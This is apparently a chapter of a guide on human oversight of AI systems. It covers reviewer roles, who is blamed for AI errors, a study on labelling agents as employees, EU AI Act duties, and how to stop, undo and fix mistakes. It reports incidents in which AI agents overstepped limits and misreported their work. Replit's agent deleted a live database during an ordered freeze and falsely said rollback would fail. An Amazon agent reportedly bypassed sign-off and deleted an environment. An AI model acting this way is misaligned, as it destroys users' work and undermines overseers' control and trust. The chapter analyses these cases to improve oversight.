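The phrase "human in the loop" can refer to several people. The user relies on the AI system's output to do her job. The reviewer checks that output. The owner is the named person who answers for the system's work and has the authority to change or stop it. The supplier builds or sells the system. In the accounts department, the user is a clerk who enters invoices and sends out approved payments, the reviewer is the manager who signs, and the owner might be the finance director.

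One person often has more than one role. A developer who asks an agent for a software change and is the only person to read it is both user and reviewer, which saves time but removes the independent check. Having no owner is worse, because a reviewer who notices the same error every week cannot report it to anyone who can change the system.

The accounts department could divide authority like this:

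| Role | Accept | Override | Pause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User (clerk) | May use approved drafts but not approve them | May send a doubtful draft back to the reviewer | May halt payments and must tell the owner at once | Corrects ledger entries |
| Reviewer (manager) | Approves drafts up to a set amount | May reject or change any draft | May halt payments and must tell the owner at once | Asks the payee to return the money |
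| Owner (finance director) | Decides which drafts need no review | May change the rules for a whole class of drafts | May suspend the system, and alone may restart it | Orders a search for similar errors and changes the process |
| Supplier (software company) | No authority | No authority | May withdraw a faulty version | Fixes the software |

Anyone may pause the payments, because an unnecessary pause only delays them by a few hours, while hesitating could let many wrong ones go out. Only the owner may restart them, because the owner can first find out whether somebody has fixed the cause. The supplier can repair its software but cannot know which of its customer's payments were wrong.

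Suppliers may also limit what they owe when their software fails. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that one large provider's updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A business that accepts such terms may still owe compensation to the people it harms. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a traveller whom its chatbot had misinformed, a case that IT Brew's *Who’s accountable when there’s an AI disaster?* (2025) also cites. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

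US law may become stricter for suppliers and their customers. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Dickinson Wright, it could expose companies that build or run AI agents to civil and criminal liability when those agents hack into other systems. It is still a bill, and it would not cover an ordinary duplicate payment.

### What a reviewer needs

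It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible for an approval only if she could have refused it. To do so, she needs expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from being penalised for refusing. If any one of these is missing, the check can be worthless.

The accounts manager with 300 drafts to clear before five o'clock does not have time to check them properly, which would take her 30 hours at 6 minutes each. She also needs evidence from outside the draft, such as the payment ledger, enough knowledge of the business to recognise an odd order, and the authority to hold a payment even when a supplier is complaining. Her need for protection from blame for delays is the easiest to overlook. If the department criticises her for every late payment but seldom notices a wrong one, signing is the safer choice for her.

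ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* collects similar advice, mostly from executives at software companies, so it is informed opinion rather than evidence. Donna Wilczek of Basware, which sells invoicing software, warns that employees with a long queue of unexplained recommendations will click through them and then take the blame for decisions they could not realistically challenge. The article recommends showing reviewers the information the agent used and the action it proposes, and letting them refuse "without having to fight the workflow".

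Daria Hvizdalova of Make, another software company, argues that if people approve 99% of what the AI proposes, the approval is probably a rubber stamp. But the approval rate alone barely separates a good reviewer from a poor one when errors are rare. If only 1% of drafts are wrong, a perfect reviewer would also approve 99%. If 2% are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98%, while one who catches 40% of the errors and raises no false alarms approves 99.2%. Planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches is a better test, although it takes more work.

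Asking reviewers how careful they are is not enough to establish that they check AI output well. In a Microsoft survey cited by ITPro, 86% of AI users said they treated its output as a starting point and remained responsible for the thinking. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions in Dratsch's experiment might well have said the same.

### Whom leaders and workers blame

Business leaders do not agree on who should answer for a serious AI mistake. The evidence comes from Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), an annual study by the University of Pennsylvania's business school and the research firm GBK Collective. The whole study covers 1,416 leaders and employees at US companies, according to Wharton and GBK Collective's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026), a press release. Entrepreneur reports how more than 1,000 leaders answered the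 question about blame:

| Who should answer for a serious mistake by an AI agent | Share of leaders |
|---|---|
| The employee using the agent | about a quarter |
| That employee's manager | about a quarter |
| The company's risk team | about a quarter |
| The AI vendor | around 10% |
| Unsure | around 10% |

Some of this disagreement may come from the question, since leaders may picture different mistakes when they answer it. A leader who imagines an employee giving careless instructions would reasonably choose the employee, while one who imagines an agent with access to too many systems might choose the risk team. The disagreement still matters, because a company that has not decided who is responsible beforehand will have to decide during an incident. Jeremy Korst, who co-led the study, told Bloomberg that when he asks senior leaders who is responsible, they most often say they have never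 thought about it, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese news report.

In the same report, 48% of the managers surveyed said AI could do the work but needed a person's approval before acting, 35% used it for suggestions or drafts, and 17% let it act autonomously with monitoring or spot checks. So in most of these companies, a person makes the last decision before an error takes effect, and that person is easy to identify afterwards, whether or not they had a real chance to catch the error.

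People in IT expect their own leaders to be blamed when AI agents make mistakes. Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,001 senior IT decision-makers at large US organisations. Three in four expected IT leadership to be held responsible if an agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer, more than twice the share who would blame the vendor. Yet six in ten agreed that IT had never formally approved most of the agents in use. Workato commissioned the survey and has an interest in that last finding because it sells software for controlling agents. CIO Dive reports on another vendor's survey of more than 2,500 technology executives, in which over half said their organisation held the chief information officer responsible for AI errors.

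Workers disagree about who is to blame when an AI agent fails. In a survey by Asana, which makes work-management software, 20% blamed the end user, 18% blamed IT and 9% blamed the agent's creator. Another 39% said that nobody was responsible or that they did not know who was, according to Startups Magazine. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports that only 34% of top executives in a survey by the consultancy Pearl Meyer found it consistently clear who makes decisions about AI, compared with 53% of board members.

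These percentages measure different things, because the Wharton researchers asked who should answer for a mistake, while respondents to the IT survey said who would. Almost a quarter of the IT decision-makers said they would be expected to lose their jobs after a serious public incident, but an IT director could give that answer and still believe that the risk team should be responsible.

### An experiment on calling AI an employee

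Some companies now give AI agents names, job descriptions and places on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes how carefully managers check an agent's work. Of the 1,261 finance and human resources managers they surveyed, 23% said their employer listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts.

About a week later, 857 of these managers returned for an experiment, and the researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Finance managers received budgets and the others received job descriptions. The researchers randomly assigned each manager to be told that the documents came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. The documents were identical in all three groups.

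The main measure of accuracy was the F1 score, which falls when reviewers miss errors or raise false alarms. If P is the share of a reviewer's flags that point to real errors and d is her detection rate, then F1 = 2Pd / (P + d).

Across all the managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes, but differences appeared among those whose organisations already had AI agents on the organisation chart. Each figure in the right-hand column below is the average for the "AI tool" label plus the estimated effect of the "AI employee" label.

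| Managers with AI agents on the chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Share of errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

Accuracy fell by 7 points, or about 16%, and escalation rose by 22 points. Calling the drafter a human employee produced no comparable fall in accuracy, so the word "employee" alone does not explain the result. Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers treat a tool's output as their own work, which they must verify, and an AI employee's output as someone else's. One manager said that nobody would penalise the AI for a mistake, then added that the fault was "on the technology". In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes another organisation where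 people would say "Kevin made a mistake" about an agent named Kevin. The agent cannot lose a bonus or be sued, so the people around it still have to deal with the consequences.

The rise in escalation is less worrying than it may seem. Managers who saw the "AI employee" label checked less well, but they were better at recognising when somebody else should look. The researchers rewarded managers for requesting another review if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and penalised them for requesting one if they had caught most. The label made managers in this subgroup about 17 points more likely to decide correctly whether to request one.

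Whether this protects the organisation depends on the next reviewer. Suppose she catches 37% of the errors remaining in the drafts she receives, and managers escalate good and bad reviews equally often. About 51% of errors then escape under either label. Escalation makes up for the weaker first check, but it requires 44% more second reviews, and the organisation may already be short of review time.

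Several things limit the result. The paper is a preliminary draft dated 13 March 2026. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to the subgroup, it contained about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label. Of the 813 managers, 100 submitted no reviewed documents. The gap between the subgroup and other managers was clear for escalation and accuracy, but the shifts in responsibility were significant only at the 10% level. Organisations chose whether to put AI on the chart, so something else about them may explain why the label mattered in the subgroup. Wiles and colleagues tested industry, company size and managers' own use of AI, but none of these reproduced the pattern.

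The descriptions differed in more than the label. Managers in the first group read that they had "recently started using" the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Some managers may have checked the tool's drafts more carefully because it was new.

The same caution applies to the published version of the experiment, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues. The summary on the website of their employer, the consultancy BCG, cites a study of more than 1,200 managers and reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors. It does not mention that the effect appeared only in a subgroup. The 16% in the draft is the fall in F1. The fall in errors caught works out at about 19%, which may be why the published figure is slightly higher.

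### Managing agents like team members

Microsoft's advice seems to contradict this research. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* reports that Jared Spataro, a Microsoft marketing executive, predicted in 2025 that every worker would become an "agent boss" who builds, delegates to and manages agents. A logistics executive whom Wiles and colleagues interviewed called his company's agent a peer with a job description and performance targets.

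Much of what this side recommends is ordinary supervision. A manager gives the agent a defined task, limits what it can access and reviews its work. Alexander Feick of the security company eSentire calls the necessary skill "delegation with verification". His teams broke work into small tasks they could verify, asked the model for evidence and alternatives, and treated its output as a rough draft. In a ten-month trial at eSentire, 45 security analysts asked GPT-4 more than 3,000 questions. Only 4% of these questions were requests for an explicit recommendation. The analysts used the model mainly to interpret evidence and made the decisions themselves. The trial covered one group of specialists and does not show that managing AI this way reduces errors.

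The critics object to giving an AI agent an employee's status, but Wiles and colleagues do not advise against giving it defined tasks or evaluating it regularly. They recommend that every agent have a human owner who answers for it, that organisations set minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes work, and that escalation add to careful checking rather than replace it. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* quotes Wiles as saying, more strongly, that a person owns every agent and will be held responsible if it does something wrong.

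An organisation could follow both sets of advice. The accounts department could give its system a written list of permitted actions and a monthly accuracy review, but call it "the invoice system" and put the finance director's name beside it on any chart. The department would probably lose little by dropping the system's human name, because in the experiment the "AI employee" label did not make managers more eager to adopt AI or learn to work with it.

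Calling an agent a tool may also have drawbacks. ITPro points out that the word can hide an agent's ability to act across several systems. A manager who thinks of an agent as a spreadsheet might give it access she would never give a new colleague. The experiment cannot show whether this happens, because the managers reviewed finished documents and did not decide what an agent could access. It also did not test supervision practices separately from the label.

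### When people blame the human more

The managers in that subgroup shifted responsibility towards the AI. But in other experiments, people assigned more responsibility for a mistake to a person who worked with an AI system than to one who worked with another human.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) reported a related result in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. They described crashes in which a car that two drivers controlled jointly killed a pedestrian, and asked people to allocate blame. When only one driver had made an error, people blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine had both made errors, people blamed the machine less.

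These findings are compatible because the people judging were in different positions. The managers were judging their own work, and a manager who has missed an error benefits if ALEX-3 shares the responsibility. Someone reading about a stranger's crash has nothing to gain from blaming the machine. She may also see the machine as carrying out its instructions, and the human as the only one who could have chosen differently.

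The comparisons also differ. The fall of 9 points in the labelling experiment is between two names for an AI system, while the other experiments compare an AI partner with a human one. The managers' answers allow a rough version of that second comparison:

| Source of the drafts, as described to the manager | Responsibility managers assigned to themselves, AI not on the chart | Responsibility managers assigned to themselves, AI on the chart |
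|---|---|---|
| AI employee | 62% | 42% |
| Human employee | 56% | 57% |

Managers took slightly more responsibility when the drafter was an AI than when it was a person if AI was not on the organisation chart, in line with the other experiments, but less if it was. The groups were small and the estimates imprecise, but the results suggest that people hold the human responsible by default and that an organisation can weaken this tendency by treating the AI as a member of staff. In a single incident, a manager could blame the AI while her customers and employer blame her.

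### The moral crumple zone

Blaming the person closest to an AI system's mistake can be unfair to that person and unhelpful to the organisation. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how responsibility for a failure can fall on someone who had little control over the automated system. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

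One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. The speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious errors, but they had little practice flying manually at that altitude, because the automation normally did it. An account that covers only their errors leaves out decisions that airlines and manufacturers made years earlier.

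The accounts manager is in a similar position. She signed the duplicate payment, but the decisions to buy the system and give her 300 drafts a day may not be in any record of the incident. The IT leaders who expect to answer for agents they never approved could also be in a crumple zone, even though they are much more senior.

The idea does not excuse every reviewer. If the manager had only one draft to check, with the ledger open beside it and plenty of time, she should answer for approving a duplicate. Writing in ITPro, Wilczek assigns responsibility according to control. She argues that an executive who approves an agent's role is responsible for that design, and that an employee who reviews a case is responsible only for the decision she could actually make.

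Planting known errors in the work can help show whether other reviewers would have made the same mistake. If the department's reviewers catch only 40% of planted duplicates, most of them would probably have missed this one too. Retraining or replacing one manager would then do little to stop the next duplicate from being missed, and the owner should look at the workload and the evidence on the screen. If her colleagues catch 90%, it makes more sense to ask what she did differently.

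### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act divides some of these duties between the supplier and the organisation that uses the system. They apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Software that drafts invoice approvals probably falls outside that class, although the accounts department could still use the rules as a model.

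Article 14 concerns how suppliers design these systems. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Depending on the circumstances, the design must enable them to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
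- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 requires organisations that deploy the system to follow its instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and they must report serious incidents.

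The list in Article 26 covers most of what a reviewer needs but omits time and protection from penalty. An organisation could argue that it had met the requirement by training a reviewer, even if she has only seconds for each case. A regulator might reply that she lacked the necessary support. Article 14 has a similar limit. A supplier can tell people about automation bias, but general warnings have a poor record of preventing it.

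The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. The organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do particular harm, EU or national law can waive the requirement for a second person if the requirement is deemed disproportionate.

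The second person adds less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, both confirm 1% when their mistakes are unrelated, but 5.5% when the correlation between them is 0.5. Two officers comparing the same blurred image with the same photograph could easily be closer to 5.5%. A second officer might help more by checking other evidence, such as where the person on the list is known to be.

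None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, credit and biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

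### Oversight by a team

One reviewer rarely has all the expertise oversight requires. The accounts manager understands invoices but may not know why the software misreads them or what the supplier's contract covers. In IT Brew, Nathan Olson of the consultancy Baker Tilly suggests dividing the work so that the business unit answers for outputs and their review, IT for safe use and data protection, and the legal and risk teams for compliance. After a data leak, for instance, the lawyers would find out whether the supplier has to delete the data, IT would fix the weakness that allowed the leak, and the business unit would work out which customers were affected.

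A team can also find problems that can't be seen in a single case. A reviewer who corrects one wrong tax code has no reason for alarm, but someone who reviews a month of corrections may see that they all began after a software update. ITPro describes a specialist who would watch for rising correction rates, unusual sequences of actions and confident answers from a system whose accuracy is falling. Janet Bastiman of Napier AI, which sells compliance software, warns that someone who can validate models but doesn't understand the work could miss the most serious change. An expert in the software and an expert in invoices would therefore have to look for problems together.

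The evidence for teams is indirect. Skitka's two-person crews watched the same displays and did no better than people working alone. The scientist and the agents at Brookhaven looked at different evidence and caught different errors. A team is therefore more likely to help if its members bring different knowledge than if they have the same training and watch the same displays.

Teams can also make it harder to say who answers for a mistake. If business, IT and legal each own part of the oversight, each may expect another to stop a failing system. The accounts department could avoid this by letting the whole team look for errors and recommend changes, while only the finance director, as owner, decides. She would also need a deputy with the same authority, because the system keeps running while she is on holiday.

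If three people meet for an hour a week, they use 180 minutes in which they could have checked 30 drafts properly. Among the riskiest drafts, 3.3% are wrong and a check catches 80% of errors, so those 30 checks would catch about 0.8 errors. The meeting is therefore worth its time if it prevents roughly one wrong payment a week. The team might easily do that by finding the faulty matching rule behind the duplicates, but probably not by reading the same short list of corrections every week.

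## Stopping, undoing and fixing a mistake

When someone reports an escaped error, the organisation has to prevent further damage, repair the damage already done and change whatever caused it. The order matters, because if the accounts department restores an old copy of its system before anyone saves the logs, it may recover its data but lose the evidence of what went wrong.

### Eight steps from stopping to resuming

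| Step | Who acts | What they need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the system | Whoever notices the error | A stop control that somebody has tested |
| 2. Find every affected case | Someone who knows the data | Logs of each action, its inputs and the software version |
| 3. Undo what can be undone | IT staff for data, the reviewer for payments | Backups, permission to restore them, and practice |
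| 4. Tell those affected | The owner | Contact details and a rule about whom to tell |
| 5. Find the cause | Users, IT staff and the supplier together | The logs and a saved copy of the faulty setup |
| 6. Change something | Whoever controls the faulty part | Authority to change it |
| 7. Test the change | Someone who did not make it | Past cases with known correct answers |
| 8. Resume | The owner, who alone may restart the system | A restart condition set in advance |

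Some steps can overlap. The department should ask the bank to recall a payment at once, for instance, and look for the cause later.

A stop control has to cover work already queued or under way. Wang and colleagues describe a trading agent in which an attacker had queued instructions that nobody noticed until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet. At an Australian telecommunications firm, an agent kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and stopping it did not recall the technicians already on the road. An accounts department would have the same problem if its software sent the bank a batch of payments and somebody stopped the software five minutes later. The department could test its stop control on a quiet day by stopping the software and checking that no payments leave afterwards.

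The department should check every payment the faulty matching rule could have affected, because other suppliers may also have resent invoices under new numbers. If the rule has been in use for ten weeks, it has handled 20,000 drafts. Searching the ledger for payments of the same amount to the same supplier might find 150 pairs, which would take 15 hours to check at 6 minutes each. That search would miss a duplicate that included a late fee, so the department should also check a random sample of the other payments.

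People who need to hear about an error may have no connection with whoever was using the AI system. One agent exploring a booking service removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore her place. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, an AI support agent at the software company Cursor told customers about a policy that did not exist, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions. Fixing the agent would not have corrected those customers' beliefs, so somebody also had to contact them.

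### Which actions can be undone

| Action | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Correct or delete it | Nothing, if nobody has used it |
| Database change with a backup | Restore the backup | Loss of correct entries made since the backup |
| Sent message | Send a correction to every recipient | Decisions people made after reading the first message |
| Payment | Ask the bank or the recipient to return it | Delay, or the whole loss if the recipient refuses |
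| Harm to a person | Treat or compensate the person | Some or all of the harm |

The type of action is only a rough guide to whether it can be undone. A deleted file is easy to restore if it went to a recycle bin, but may be impossible to recover if the command bypassed the bin, as a command from Google's Antigravity agent did. Wang and colleagues argue that undoing an action depends on what it leaves intact, so an organisation has to keep actions reversible by limiting what the agent may do, since an undo button added later cannot restore a deleted backup.

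Organisations can make some actions easier to reverse. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes a cleaning company whose agent updated job records and might have overwritten good ones. The consultant CJ Combs added a temporary store for new records so that employees could undo mistaken updates. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends leaving critical changes to an ordinary script, which follows fixed steps and can save an "undo file" describing the original state. The security company Rubrik sells software that takes snapshots and can reverse an agent's changes to files and databases. But its head of AI, Devvret Rishi, warns that bank transfers and other actions outside the organisation's control are harder to undo. An accounts department could hold approved payments until the end of the day, so that staff have a few hours to cancel a mistaken one before it is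 sent.

Approval should come before irreversible actions because a later check can find the error but not recover the loss. If a check would find the same errors before or after an action, checking beforehand saves an average of p × d × K per action, where p is the error rate, d is the detection rate, and K is the cost of repair plus any loss that remains. Checking beforehand is worthwhile if this saving exceeds the cost of making every action wait.

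Suppose 2% of payments are wrong and the manager catches 80% of the errors. If a supplier would refuse to return a mistaken €14,200, checking first saves an average of about €227 per payment. If the supplier would return the money and recovering it would take €100 of staff time, checking first saves only €1.60. The department might therefore check payments to unfamiliar recipients before they go out, and review payments to regular suppliers on Friday. If an action could injure someone, most organisations would require approval even if errors were very rare.

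Approval requests should be few enough that reviewers don't approve them without checking. Combs added a confirmation step to a scheduling agent that could otherwise book a meeting with the wrong person. The agent shows the user the proposed schedule to check before asking them to confirm it.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and included eleven warnings in capital letters in his instructions. According to SaaStr, the database contained 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

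The freeze was only text in the agent's instructions, and SaaStr concluded that users had no way to enforce one on Replit's platform. The app also used the same database for testing and live data, which SaaStr had not realised. This meant an agent that was supposed to be developing the app could delete live records.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system or its data to an earlier state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, and a Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that saved checkpoints had made it possible to reverse the mistake. The Stack plays down the incident as "a social media storm in a vibe-coded teacup", partly because Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer. He told Fortune that he should have challenged it. Still, a user who believed the answer might have given up on recoverable data, so somebody should know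 how to restore a backup without asking the agent that caused the damage.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it also produced an apology and an explanation that it had panicked at empty query results. The explanation is poor evidence of the cause, because the agent had been wrong about its own platform's recovery function. Engineers can verify that the database was shared and that the agent had access to it.

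Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and an investigation, NDTV reported. The company began separating development databases from live ones that weekend, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the beta version that followed. Masad also said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget, so Replit made it search the documentation before answering. The company also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything.

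Separation is the strongest of these fixes because it blocks the agent from live data by default, even if the agent does not follow its instructions. Access to documentation makes a correct answer about recovery more likely but does not prevent a deletion. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

Replit now documents separate procedures for restoring the development and live databases. Rolling back to a checkpoint restores the code, the development database and the agent's memory, but never the live database. In the older instructions, *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback changed the development database only if the user selected it. To restore live data, someone with editing rights chooses a moment within a set period, seven days by default. The data return to their state at that moment, so correct entries made since then are lost too. Restoring the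 data does not change the code, and an app may fail if the two no longer match, so the user may have to roll back both.

The length of that period determines how quickly somebody must notice an error. If errors occur evenly through a 30-day month and the accounts department finds them only when it reconciles at the end, a seven-day period would cover about 23% of them. The 28-day period that Replit offers on its more expensive plans would cover about 93%, but it uses more storage.

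### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

In December 2025 an AI agent was involved in an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The press and the company disagree about the cause. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage interrupted one system for 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that AI tools had been involved in two outages, which were "small but entirely foreseeable", and that engineers had let the agent act without human intervention.

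Amazon attributes the December outage to user error, namely a misconfigured role (a set of access rights). It says the outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, saying that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. An AWS spokesperson said that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, PYMNTS reports in *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

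These accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. Excessive permissions could have been the latent condition and the agent's deletion the active failure. The remaining disagreement is over whether using an agent made the outage more likely. That depends on whether an engineer with the same access would have deleted the environment by hand, which can't be determined from one incident.

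The accounts also differ over the controls in place. Wang and colleagues say Kiro bypassed an existing two-person sign-off, while Amazon says it introduced mandatory peer review for production access afterwards. Amazon calls the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the other event happened elsewhere in the company.

A second dispute followed in March 2026, after four serious incidents in one week on Amazon's retail website. One lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. The Financial Times, which saw both versions of the document, reported that the reference was removed before the meeting it was prepared for.

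The newspaper's article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, also reported a new rule that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. It attributed the rule to a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented the rule as already in force.

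*'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denies that any such rule applies. In its own statement, Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, it says, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. But Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* reports that an internal document obtained by Business Insider linked a store outage to Amazon's coding assistant Q.

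Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, but neither side has confirmed this, so Amazon is not a safe example of a company that requires senior approval of AI-assisted changes. Under such a rule, senior engineers would have to read many more changes, and they might still miss cases like the wiki error, because an engineer who takes an AI tool's advice and then makes the change by hand may not think of it as AI-assisted. In the note, Treadwell also proposed "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store, according to CNBC's reporting, which Roytburg cites. Choosing which changes to check by how much damage they could do would cover risky ones whether or not an AI tool contributed to them.

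### Where to make the fix

An organisation can correct a mistake at several levels. The times below are rough estimates for the accounts department.

| Level | Example | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single output | Correct one ledger entry | Minutes | One case | The cause remains |
| Instructions | Tell the system to look for repeated amounts | Minutes to hours | Later drafts that use the instructions | More false alarms, and the system may not comply |
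| Reference data | Merge two records for one supplier | Hours to days | Every system that reads the data | Other systems may rely on the old records |
| Permissions | Remove the system's right to send payments | Minutes to hours | Every action of that type | Legitimate payments wait as well |
| Workflow | Compare supplier, amount and date before any payment | Days to weeks | Every invoice, whoever drafted the approval | Delay and extra work |
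| Model | Have the supplier retrain or replace it | Weeks to months | Often every customer | New errors in other tasks |

Correcting a single output is quick, but the underlying cause will keep producing errors. If the faulty matching rule lets through three duplicate payments a week and each takes eight hours to sort out, staff spend 24 hours a week on repairs. If replacing the rule took 40 hours, staff would recover that time in less than two weeks.

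Instructions are almost as quick to change, but an AI agent doesn't always follow them. Wang and colleagues point out that a prohibition in a prompt is one request among others, and the agent can still do what it prohibits. Removing a permission prevents the action, provided the agent can't use anyone's access rights to do it another way.

Reversing the engineer's change would have ended the incident at Amazon, but the outdated wiki page could still have misled the next person who asked the AI tool. The page itself needed correcting, and Amazon says it has since updated its internal guidance. Correcting the original source is not always enough, because an AI system may keep a copy. Microsoft's Copilot assistant continued to return content from more than 20,000 GitHub code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them.

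A change to the workflow takes longer, but it can also catch people's mistakes. The department could combine a quick fix with a slower one. Today it could remove the system's permission to send payments, then replace the matching rule over the next two weeks and restore the permission once the new rule passes its tests.

### Why a correction may not last

Telling a language model about its mistake usually affects only the current session. The model produces each reply from its parameters, which its developer set during training, and from the text it receives. If a clerk writes that a new invoice number does not always mean a new purchase, her message becomes part of that text and can improve later replies in the same session, but it does not change the parameters. A colleague's new session starts without her message, so the model may repeat the mistake.

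Some products save notes for later sessions, but a correction carries over only if it is in the notes, reaches the model and affects its output. A rollback can also remove the correction. On Replit, restoring a checkpoint returns the agent's memory to its earlier state, so a user who corrects the agent and then rolls back may undo the correction as well as the damage. To make a correction last, the user should put it in the app's written instructions or, preferably, in a rule outside the model, and then try the original case in a new session.

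Even a supplier's correction may not last. Microsoft Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. Microsoft removed the claim, but it reappeared after three days. One successful test on the day of a fix is therefore weak evidence that the error is permanently gone.

### How an update can create new errors

An update can make an AI system more accurate and still make the people who use it less effective. In the experiments in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), people learned from experience when to accept an AI system's recommendations. When an update raised the system's accuracy but introduced errors in cases where people had learned to trust it, the human-AI team performed worse.

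The paper measures this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right.

A compatibility score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. Suppose the old invoice system gets 900 of 1,000 drafts right and the new one gets 940 right, but only 870 drafts are right under both. The compatibility score is 870/900, or about 0.97. Total errors fall from 100 to 60, but 30 of those 60 are in drafts the old system got right.

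Now suppose the manager has learned where the old system fails. She catches 80% of errors there, but only 20% elsewhere because she checks those drafts quickly. The old system makes 100 errors, all where she expects them, and she misses 20. The updated system makes 60 errors, 30 where she expects them and 30 elsewhere. She misses 6 of the first group and 24 of the second, or 30 in total, so more wrong payments go out even though the system makes 40% fewer errors. These figures are invented, and her detection rate might recover as she learns where the new version fails.

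Bansal and colleagues also propose a training method that gives extra weight to errors the old version did not make. This can improve compatibility but sometimes reduces accuracy. An organisation that cannot retrain the model can at least tell reviewers which kinds of case the update has affected and have them check those more carefully for a while.

Developers use regression tests to find new errors before they cause harm. They keep a fixed set of past cases with known answers and rerun it after every change. The accounts department's set should include the duplicate invoice, other past errors, and correct invoices that look suspicious. For example, a cleaning company might charge the same amount for two offices on the same day, and the new matching rule could wrongly block the second payment.

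Language models can give different answers to the same input, so each test case needs several runs. If a fault appears in 20% of runs, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it, while ten runs have about an 11% chance. Even a thorough set of tests can only show that old problems have not returned, because it doesn't include tests for errors nobody has seen yet.

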